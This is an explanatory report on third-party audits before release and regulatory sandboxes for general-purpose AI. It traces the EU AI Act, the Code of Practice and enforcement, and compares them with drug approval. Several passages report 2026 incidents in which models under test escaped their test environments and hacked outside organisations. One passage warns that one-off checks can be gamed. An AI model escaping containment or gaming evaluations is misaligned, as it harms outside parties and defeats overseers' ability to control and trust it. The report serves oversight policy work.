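# Third-party audits before market release for general-purpose AI, and supervised testing in real-world conditions

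## What pre-market audits and regulatory sandboxes are

A pre-market audit is an examination that an independent body must complete before a product can be sold. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator supervises the development or trial of a new product for a limited time and under agreed conditions. A single rule could combine the two for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Under such a rule, a company could release a new model only after independent auditors had examined it, partly using evidence from supervised trials with real users.

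The European think tank interface points out that European law already requires outside assessment of medical devices and machines, and it argues for similar treatment of AI models. Most AI rules now in force require less. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists proposals to go further, ranging from audits of particular uses, to private organisations that would certify models, to a government body that would approve AI systems before release. The Center, an American civil liberties group, also warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

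### One model inside many products

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other companies' systems and applications (the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definition). Older writing calls much the same thing a foundation model. The company that trains and releases the model is the developer, or in EU terms the provider.

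A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities match or come close to the current best. Lawmakers usually define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines them by performance and includes any model no more than a year behind the best.

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. An ordinary person cannot use it until someone adds other parts, such as a screen to type into. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of the EU AI Act, reserves the word "system" for a model combined with such parts. Other companies can use a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which their software sends requests and receives answers. Some developers let anyone download the weights. Either way,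 a customer may be able to train the model further and produce a new one.

Because training a model near the frontier is very expensive and connecting to a finished one is cheap, most companies that want AI in their products build on another company's model. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, contrast this with earlier practice, in which one organisation designed an advanced model and deployed it for one use. Now one organisation builds the model and many others adapt it, so a tutoring app, a bank's letter-writing tool and a programmer's assistant may all use the same underlying model.

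The main reason for examining the model itself is that a repair made there improves many applications at once. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model it uses. But whether an answer does harm often depends on where the model is used and who reads the answer, and nobody examining the weights in advance can foresee every use. Mökander and colleagues therefore recommend combining three kinds of audit: a governance audit of the developer as an organisation, a model audit after initial training and before release, and application audits of the products built on the model. A requirement to audit models before release would rely mainly on the governance and model audits.

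### Who does the checking

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the standard terms product regulators use for different kinds of checks. In a first-party check, the maker checks its own product. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying access. A third-party check comes from a body independent of both the maker and the users.

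AI writers often use "second party" differently from product regulators. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) defines a second-party reviewer as one with a contract with the company under review. Outside testers who see a developer's confidential information usually do so under such a contract, so they can still be third parties under the product regulators' definition but not under the AI writers' definition. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree. It depends on whether the company chooses which systems the reviewer sees and what questions the reviewer may ask, whether it can withhold the findings, and whether the reviewer hopes for more work from it. METR, a research organisation that has run evaluations with leading developers, has cautioned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

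Here, a third-party audit means that a body independent of the developer checks the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A contract with the developer does not by itself disqualify a body, but it is a reason to ask Bogen's questions.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example by giving it 500 hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An audit is broader, and Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

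An auditor would treat the score on the hacking tasks as one piece of evidence. The auditor would also ask whether the company will ship the same model that the testers saw, whether it set its danger threshold before or after it knew the result, and how it handled any employee objections to the release.

The older vocabulary of product safety makes the same distinction. Under the international standard that Carnahan and Phelps follow, testing only produces information about whether a product meets its requirements. Stating that it does is a separate step, called attestation. An attestation by the maker is a declaration, and one by an independent body is a certification. Carnahan and Phelps say that regulators generally accept a maker's declaration where failure would do little damage, penalties are adequate and there is some way to remove bad products from the market. The last condition is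 difficult for AI, because a developer cannot recall model weights that others have already downloaded.

In EU law, a conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. In some cases the maker carries it out, and in others an outside organisation does. A notified body is an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to do these assessments. However, the AI Act's definition of conformity assessment, in Article 3, refers to "high-risk" AI systems and not to general-purpose models.

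Much of what is now called AI auditing would not count as an audit in other fields. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing AI systems whose parts have to work together, found that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and were closer to evaluations. About two thirds were concepts or proposals, so the finding probably reflects a young field more than bad practice. Still, a law that required "an audit" without defining the word could be satisfied by a set of test scores.

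### Gates, yearly audits, reports and voluntary tests

Four kinds of arrangement tend to run together in debate, and they differ in what happens if the news is bad.

Under a pre-market gate, the developer may not release the model until a named body has approved or certified it. American rules on children's products come close to this. They require independent third-party testing, which the regulator backs with penalties, market surveillance and recalls.

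In a periodic audit, an outsider examines a company at intervals while its product is already on sale. The largest online platforms in the EU must undergo external scrutiny every year, as interface notes. Such an audit can examine a company's conduct in depth, but a model released in February and replaced in November may never be audited while it is on the market.

A reporting duty requires the developer to tell an authority or the public something, such as how it manages risk or what has gone wrong, but no outsider has to check the report. A regulator might, for example, want reports of a "serious incident", which under Article 3 includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A duty to report such incidents applies only after the harm has occurred.

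A voluntary test depends on the developer's agreement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes third-party assessments that its member firms use "where appropriate", and the firms judge what is appropriate. Brundage and colleagues report that voluntary tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then dealt with.

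Pre-release testing is a gate only if someone other than the developer can block the release. Timing alone is not enough, because voluntary tests often happen before release too.

A gate also needs a definition of release. Under Article 3, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially in the EU, whether or not anybody pays, so a free chatbot counts. Recital 97 lifts the duties on a developer that uses its own model only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anybody's rights. But it keeps the duties in every case for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose effects could spread widely. Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use, and a gate that exempted all internal use would miss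 the risk from those systems.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Engineers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computer system in which a program can run without reaching anything outside. Evaluators put models in such systems to see, for example, whether the models can break into a dummy network. Regulators use the word for the supervised legal arrangement described at the start, which may involve no isolation. From here on, "sandbox" has only the legal meaning, and "test environment" means the isolated computer system.

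The term "regulatory sandbox" entered EU AI law with the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Under the Act as adopted, a public authority sets up the sandbox, and a company may develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system in it for a limited time. The company and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses testing in conditions as close to the real world as possible. The Act calls for real-world conditions only "where appropriate", so a company can complete a sandbox without any member of the public using its product.

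Article 3 of the Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the "temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A testing plan describes who takes part, where, for how long and under what monitoring. Under the Act, informed consent means that a participant has agreed freely after learning everything about the test that is relevant to the decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change these definitions.

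Such a trial does not count as placing the system on the market if the company meets the Act's conditions. A pre-market check that relied on trial evidence would need a rule like this, because otherwise a developer would have to release the model to collect the evidence needed to release it. The Act still applies to the trial. Article 2, in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the full text, exempts research and testing before market release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

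The definition refers to a system and its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model is not a system and has no single purpose. A trial has to put the model into a specific system, such as an assistant that answers tax questions, and the organisers may learn little from it about how the same model behaves as a tutor or a programmer.

### A model awaiting release

Suppose Larkfield, an invented developer, has just trained a general-purpose model and wants to release it in eight weeks, in its own chat app and through an API. A hospital group plans to use the model to summarise patients' notes, a bank plans to use it to answer customers, and about two thousand small software firms plan to use it for purposes Larkfield doesn't know about. Larkfield's staff have tested the model and see no reason to wait. Their judgement is enough to release it unless the model must first pass a third-party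 audit, in which case somebody has to make several decisions that Larkfield would otherwise make alone or not at all.

A government institute, a private auditing firm or something like a notified body could examine the model. If Larkfield can choose among several firms, it has a motive to pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

With black-box access, examiners can question the model and read its answers, which is as far as most outside evaluations go today. With white-box access, they can also see the weights, the training data and the model's internal activity. Larkfield will worry that white-box access could expose its most valuable asset to theft, while the examiners will worry about what they might miss without it.

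If Larkfield pays the examiners, they depend on the company they are judging. Public funding would instead make taxpayers bear a cost of Larkfield's business.

The law must specify whether a favourable audit report automatically permits market release or whether an official reads it and decides. It must also define what counts as failing. Bogen advises evaluators to fix the acceptable range of results before they run a test, and to review any metric often if market entry depends on it.

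Updates may be the hardest problem. Within a month of release, Larkfield will probably have adjusted the model's safety filters, connected it to new tools and trained it a little more. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The AI Act has a related concept for AI systems, "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Requiring a new audit after every change would delay urgent safety repairs along with new features, but never requiring one would soon leave Larkfield with a certificate for a version of the model that is no longer in use.

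Each of these choices requires money or time, and the total rises with the confidence the public wants from the audit. Would requiring an audit before release make releases like Larkfield's safer, and how much money and time would it take?

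## The European Union: the proposal to audit models before sale and the law adopted

A developer such as Larkfield can release a general-purpose model in the European Union today without anyone's approval. In 2023, while the EU's institutions were negotiating the AI Act, some of those trying to influence the text wanted it to require a third-party audit before sale. The arguments for and against such a requirement apply in any jurisdiction.

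### From Article 28b to the final Act

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by intended use. Software for sorting job applications, for example, counted as high-risk, while a spam filter did not. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because developers don't release them for a single use or market. This problem became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added an article on foundation models, Article 28b, to the version of the law it adopted in June 2023.

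Article 28b listed requirements that a developer would have to meet before putting a foundation model on the market. The developer would have to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had found and reduced the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and it would have to document any risks it could not remove. It would also have to write instructions for the firms building on the model, run a quality management system and enter the model in an EU database. The article mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, and did not assign anyone outside the company to check that the requirements were met before release.

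In October 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London and Brussels, published a briefing for the negotiators titled *An EU AI Act that works for people and society*. The briefing asked for Article 28b in full and for a check the article lacked, an assessment of foundation models by notified bodies before sale. Accredited auditors would help the notified bodies and would have full API access and access to the data. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, who would have to show that the model was safe and worked.

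After a model passed the audit, the developer would release it in stages, with limits on how people could use, modify and copy it. Serious problems during this period would postpone or block the full release. The institute thought this much safer than the release of ChatGPT, which it described as beta testing on the public.

In November 2023 Spain, which then held the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, circulated a compromise with modest duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing in a joint paper that month that the risk lies in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The negotiators reached a deal in December. The final Act, which the Parliament and the Council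 adopted in June 2024, kept two tiers of duties and replaced Article 28b with a chapter on general-purpose models that does not require a third-party assessment before sale.

### The case for a gate

The argument came back in early 2025, when experts were drafting a code of practice to fill in the Act's details. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, the position paper from interface, wanted the code to make outside assessment before release the default. Put together with the Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing, their case runs roughly like this:

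1. A developer knows much more about its model than its customers or the regulator do.
2. The developer profits from releasing the model, so nobody should rely on its word alone.
3. The companies that build on the model cannot inspect it for themselves.
4. Some releases are irreversible.
5. Therefore an independent body should examine the model before release, and the developer should have to wait for a favourable result.

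The premises are mostly true. It is less clear that they support a veto over release and not some weaker kind of outside check.

Larkfield's engineers know more about their model than an official in Brussels does. A duty to disclose would narrow that gap even without an audit before sale, and the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for both. Under the disclosure duty, developers would notify the regulator when they began a large training run, and would report the computing power used and the results of capability tests. The gap also makes audits harder to run, since the auditor starts out knowing less than the company. The institute accepts that developers have most of the expertise, but treats this as a reason to put the burden of proof on them, and it expects auditors and regulators to learn with practice.

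There is no agreed standard for what a developer must prove to show that a general-purpose model is safe. Soder and Oueslati point out that assessors have great discretion over how to test a model, and they count this against internal testing because a company can choose methods that favour it. But an outside assessor would have the same discretion, and two honest assessors might reach opposite verdicts on Larkfield's model. Readers can compare the reports if assessors only publish them, but if a verdict decides whether the model goes on sale, the outcome depends on which assessor Larkfield got. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed an EU Benchmarking Institute to develop common tests and thresholds. Until a body like this has developed them, an examiner can more reliably check whether a developer kept to its own stated limits than declare a model safe.

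The gap in knowledge becomes a case for outside examination because the developer has a profit motive. Soder and Oueslati cite the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing. These examples are awkward for their purpose because outside auditors approved Enron's and Wirecard's accounts for years, and Boeing's regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The scandals do show that profit distorts what companies report, but also that an outsider whom the company picks and pays may fail to correct it. The Ada Lovelace Institute maintains that accredited third-party and government audits have consistently been better than self-assessments and contracted audits, but the research it cites concerns financial auditing and business misconduct, not AI.

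According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an accident in May 2026, in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. One missing report is limited evidence and does not establish a motive. Developers have reasons to be careful, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But those losses would come later and much of the harm would fall on other people, while a delayed launch costs the developer money at once.

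Independent examiners are also scarce. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, held a workshop on outside evaluators in July 2026. It selected 20 organisations with experience of such work, and experts from 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The field includes other organisations but is not large. Soder and Oueslati reply that a legal requirement would create the demand that new evaluation firms need. In the meantime, they would exempt a developer that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. This exemption would undermine the requirement for an audit before sale, because it would allow unexamined models onto the market and reward a half-hearted search. Without it, however, developers would have to delay releases until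 an assessor was available.

Companies that build on a model are in a weaker position than many industrial buyers. Soder and Oueslati observe that a car manufacturer can usually demand certificates from its suppliers, whereas a European start-up must accept a large AI company's terms or do without its model. Larkfield's bank could test the model with thousands of questions through the API, which a three-person software firm probably could not do, but neither can see the weights or the training data.

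The objection from France, Germany and Italy applies here, since harm often depends on how a model is used. But a hospital can correct only its own careless use of a model, not a defect in the model itself. The buyers' weak position is a reason to give them independent information, but not by itself a reason to ban unexamined models, because buyers could choose certified ones if they cared enough. A ban does more for people who never chose the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with its help.

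Some opponents fear the cost to small firms. Soder and Oueslati answer that an assessment costs very little next to the millions or billions that the largest developers spend on training, and that without one every small firm downstream must do its own checks. This argument is persuasive for firms that use models but less so for small firms that train them. Soder and Oueslati, who give no price for an assessment, expect a requirement to expand the supply of assessors and so lower prices, but a small developer would need an assessment before that happened.

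The strongest reason to examine a model before release rather than afterwards is that some effects of release cannot be undone. Larkfield cannot recall downloaded weights. Even a model behind an API can spread very fast, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users while still in beta testing. Larkfield could switch off an API in an afternoon, but that would not undo a break-in the model had already assisted. Staged release would address much of the API problem, because fewer people would be exposed when a fault was found.

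A check before sale can also come too late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported in 2026 that models under test had got into other organisations' real systems, as Soares recounts. A rule about market release would probably not have prevented those accidents.

Waiting for an examiner delays useful products and safety improvements along with dangerous models. If developers had to announce large training runs, as the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted, examiners could prepare during training. That would shorten the wait, but some tests can only be run on the finished model.

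The institute itself warns that companies can game a one-off check, citing Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Frequent updates make a single check of an AI model even less dependable. The institute proposes keeping the pre-market assessment and adding continuous monitoring, a complaints channel and access for vetted researchers. That is sensible, but it means pre-market assessment needs much the same permanent supervision as the weaker schemes. Its extra benefit has to come from the releases it stops or improves before sale.

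The premises make a good case for an independent examination whose results the regulator sees before release. The case for a veto is strongest where the developer will publish the weights or the model could do great damage quickly, and weakest for a small update to a model available only through an API.

### What the Act requires of developers

The Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Suppose Larkfield's model is new.

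Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models of any size. Larkfield must write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Finally, it must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the Act's higher tier.

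Article 51 defines that higher tier, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when the developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it, a hundred times the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission can also place a model in the higher tier when it falls below the threshold, including after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can raise such an alert by simple majority, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

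Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. However, it measures only what went into a model, and a developer with better methods can produce dangerous abilities with less computing power. The Commission can designate smaller models to cover this case, but only if someone notices that they have such abilities.

Larkfield used 3 × 10^25 operations, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If that argument fails, Article 55 adds four duties. Larkfield must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

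Article 55 does not mention outside testers, but Recital 114 does. Under the recital, developers should carry out the necessary evaluations, particularly before first putting a model on the market, and should conduct adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret the articles and create no separate duties. Even if applied as written, this one would let Larkfield test with only its own staff.

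### The Code of Practice and its outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission received in final form in July 2025, contains a firmer rule on outside testing. The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a developer can rely on it to show compliance until formal European standards exist. A developer that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. PPC Land reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code and that Meta declined.

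The first draft, from November 2024, asked signatories to arrange sufficient independent expert testing before release. The outside experts might also review the company's own evidence and the adequacy of its safeguards. The draft did not specify how much testing was sufficient or what a company should do if it could not find a tester.

The final Code is more definite and requires signatories to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own evaluations, unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second covers a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint suitable evaluators. That developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding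 whether the risks are acceptable.

The search period of twenty business days matches the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati proposed in March 2025. They did not propose the exemption for similarly safe models, which may matter more because developers often release variants of earlier models. Developers make the safety comparison themselves, under conditions set by the Code.

The final rule also gives outsiders less to examine than the first draft did. Signatories must obtain external model evaluations, but external assurance about the company's risk management as a whole applies only where appropriate. In the terms used earlier, the Code requires an outside evaluation rather than a third-party audit.

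The AI Office has not settled how to assess evaluators' independence. In October 2026 it published a report on its July workshop, where it had proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and the Office says its views are open to change. Larkfield therefore still chooses its evaluators without an official list.

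### A report and an approval

Larkfield spends four of the eight weeks before release looking for evaluators and finds a suitable firm. The firm tests the model and reports that it gives more help with cyberattacks than Larkfield's staff had thought. Larkfield adds a filter. Under the Code, Larkfield itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance. If it judges the risk acceptable, it may release the model.

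Larkfield also writes a Model Report, which describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards. Larkfield must attach any reports from the external evaluators or explain why an exemption applied. The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In some circumstances, Larkfield may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, so the Office may receive the complete report after the model is already available to the public.

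Under this procedure, the Office does not have to reply before the launch date, and the developer can launch the model without a reply. The Office's silence does not mean that it has accepted the model, and it can still act later. As with a tax return, the developer files a statement that the authority may or may not investigate.

Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined two members of the European Parliament and several researchers in an open letter to the EU's heads of government, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They objected that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

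### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

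The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission asks for access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The access can be white-box, covering the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and allowing examiners to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do, which stops the developer from learning the tests.

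This is more access than most outside evaluators get, and it drew complaints while the regulation was still a draft. The draft mentioned every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. According to PPC Land, the Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that this standard would vary between developers and that a company could not contest the terms before complying. The final regulation requires access to suit the evaluation's aims, but still allows employee-level access. It also gives companies at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, up from 14 in the draft.

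Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission face stricter checks than the evaluators Larkfield hires. The Commission must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission chooses the experts, though a developer can object to one. It may keep a standing list of experts, and it may appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

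The regulation also contains the closest thing in EU law to a block on the release of a general-purpose model. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. But it must first make a prima facie finding (one based on first appearances) that the developer has broken the Act. This puts the burden on the Commission, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal puts it on the developer. Larkfield may release its model unless the Commission finds a reason to stop it, and the Commission is unlikely to find one in time unless it is already looking.

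The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Britain's nuclear regulator had around 700 staff and its civil aviation regulator over 1,000, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing. Those regulators do much more than evaluate designs, so the figures are not equivalent, but a unit of 36 could hardly examine every important model before release.

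Lawyers also disagree about whether the Commission's powers cover a model that is not yet on the market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market, and a model still in testing may not yet count as placed on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers.

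The Commission has so far used its powers to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti* reported that about thirty companies received requests. One subject was how developers allow independent external testing, so the Office is at least checking on the Code's rule about such testing.

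After the accidents in testing, the Commission took a sharper tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to fix their own problems and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer might weaken such an order by saying it had shut the model down and was now using a different one.

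By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported. The office asked about every time a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine or an order restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model.

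## Drug approval, device certification and pollution audits

Under the EU's Code of Practice, Larkfield itself decides whether to release a model. Other industries have used different arrangements for decades. An American drug company needs a public agency's permission to sell a drug. A European maker of breast implants needs a certificate from a private body that it chooses and pays. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their pollution auditors, until the regulator and a group of economists tried an alternative on about half of the factories.

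### How a drug gets approved

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes similar controls on AI, traces American drug approval to this disaster. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

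The first version of the rule was weak because a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days, much as a developer in the EU can now release a model without a reply from the AI Office. Even so, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. Most of its victims were in other countries. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days, required trials to test effectiveness as well as safety, and stopped treating the agency's silence as approval.

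The FDA now makes two decisions about a new drug. The first comes before the company tests the drug on people. The company submits its animal tests, manufacturing details and trial plans, and the agency has 30 days to review them, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research. The agency can delay or stop the trial with a clinical hold, for example if participants would face an unreasonable risk or the investigators are not qualified. Holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments. The company then tests the drug on growing numbers of people, and the FDA makes its second decision when the company applies to sell it.

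| Phase | People | Usual length | Main purpose | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and find rarer side effects | 25–30% |
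| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Keep watching for harm | |

Multiplying these percentages shows that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Many of the others fail because they don't work, so the failure rate doesn't measure how many dangerous drugs the trials catch.

Drug trials enrol more people in each phase for a statistical reason as well as an ethical one. If a side effect strikes a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* participants suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. If none of the 100 people in a phase 1 trial has the side effect, it could therefore still affect 3% of patients. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases lowers that limit to 0.1%. Monitoring continues after approval because even that rate would mean a thousand people affected among a million patients.

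The drug company designs the trials and runs or commissions them, and the FDA gives it wide latitude. But the company has to submit its plan in advance, report serious side effects as they appear, and normally produce two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug. The FDA then decides independently whether to approve it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work. This matters less than it would with a private auditor, because a company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot take its application to a more lenient competitor.

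### Protecting the people in a trial

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, has to approve the trial before anyone enrols. Its members ask whether the risks are reasonable given what the trial may achieve, whether participants are chosen fairly, and whether the consent form tells people what they need to know. American rules require at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. According to the Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials*, the FDA also checks the consent arrangements in its own review.

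In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, because knowing could bias what they report. As a result, the doctors treating the patients can't see whether more people are dying in one group than in the other. The company therefore appoints a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. They review the data by group at agreed intervals and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The company usually pays the members, so their independence depends on conflict-of-interest rules and on a charter that the company and the committee accept before any data exist.

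The charter normally includes stopping rules, which state what results would end the trial early. These rules must account for repeated checking, which makes false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect and the committee tests for a difference five times, accepting a 5% risk of error each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires very strong evidence early and less later. At the first of five checks, the difference must be so large that chance alone would produce it in only about one in 200,000 trials. By the last check, the threshold is about one in 24. Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

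A supervised trial of an AI system could adopt all of this with few changes, but one gap would remain. Participants in a drug trial accept risks mostly to their own bodies, while an AI system on trial may also harm people who never consented, such as the recipient of a fraudulent email that a participant wrote with it.

### An FDA for AI

Several politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies have supported something like an FDA for AI. *Certified Safe* calls the general idea "approval regulation", in which a product needs approval based on experiments before it can be sold, and in some cases the regulation also covers its development. The paper lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the supporters, citing their 2023 testimony to the US Senate.

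The report argues for approval partly because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and they all follow much the same sequence of steps, so a regulator could attach a check to each step. A developer that needs approval also has to reveal what it knows. The report recommends security checks from the start of development because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

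The detailed plan draws more on aircraft certification than on drug approval. A developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would first need a Training Authorization, which would cover the model's expected capabilities, a timetable and verified security measures. During training, the regulator would draw up a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would propose experiments to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the developer would receive a deployment card stating the conditions of release. This process seems to suit general-purpose AI better than a drug trial, which usually answers one main question about one condition.

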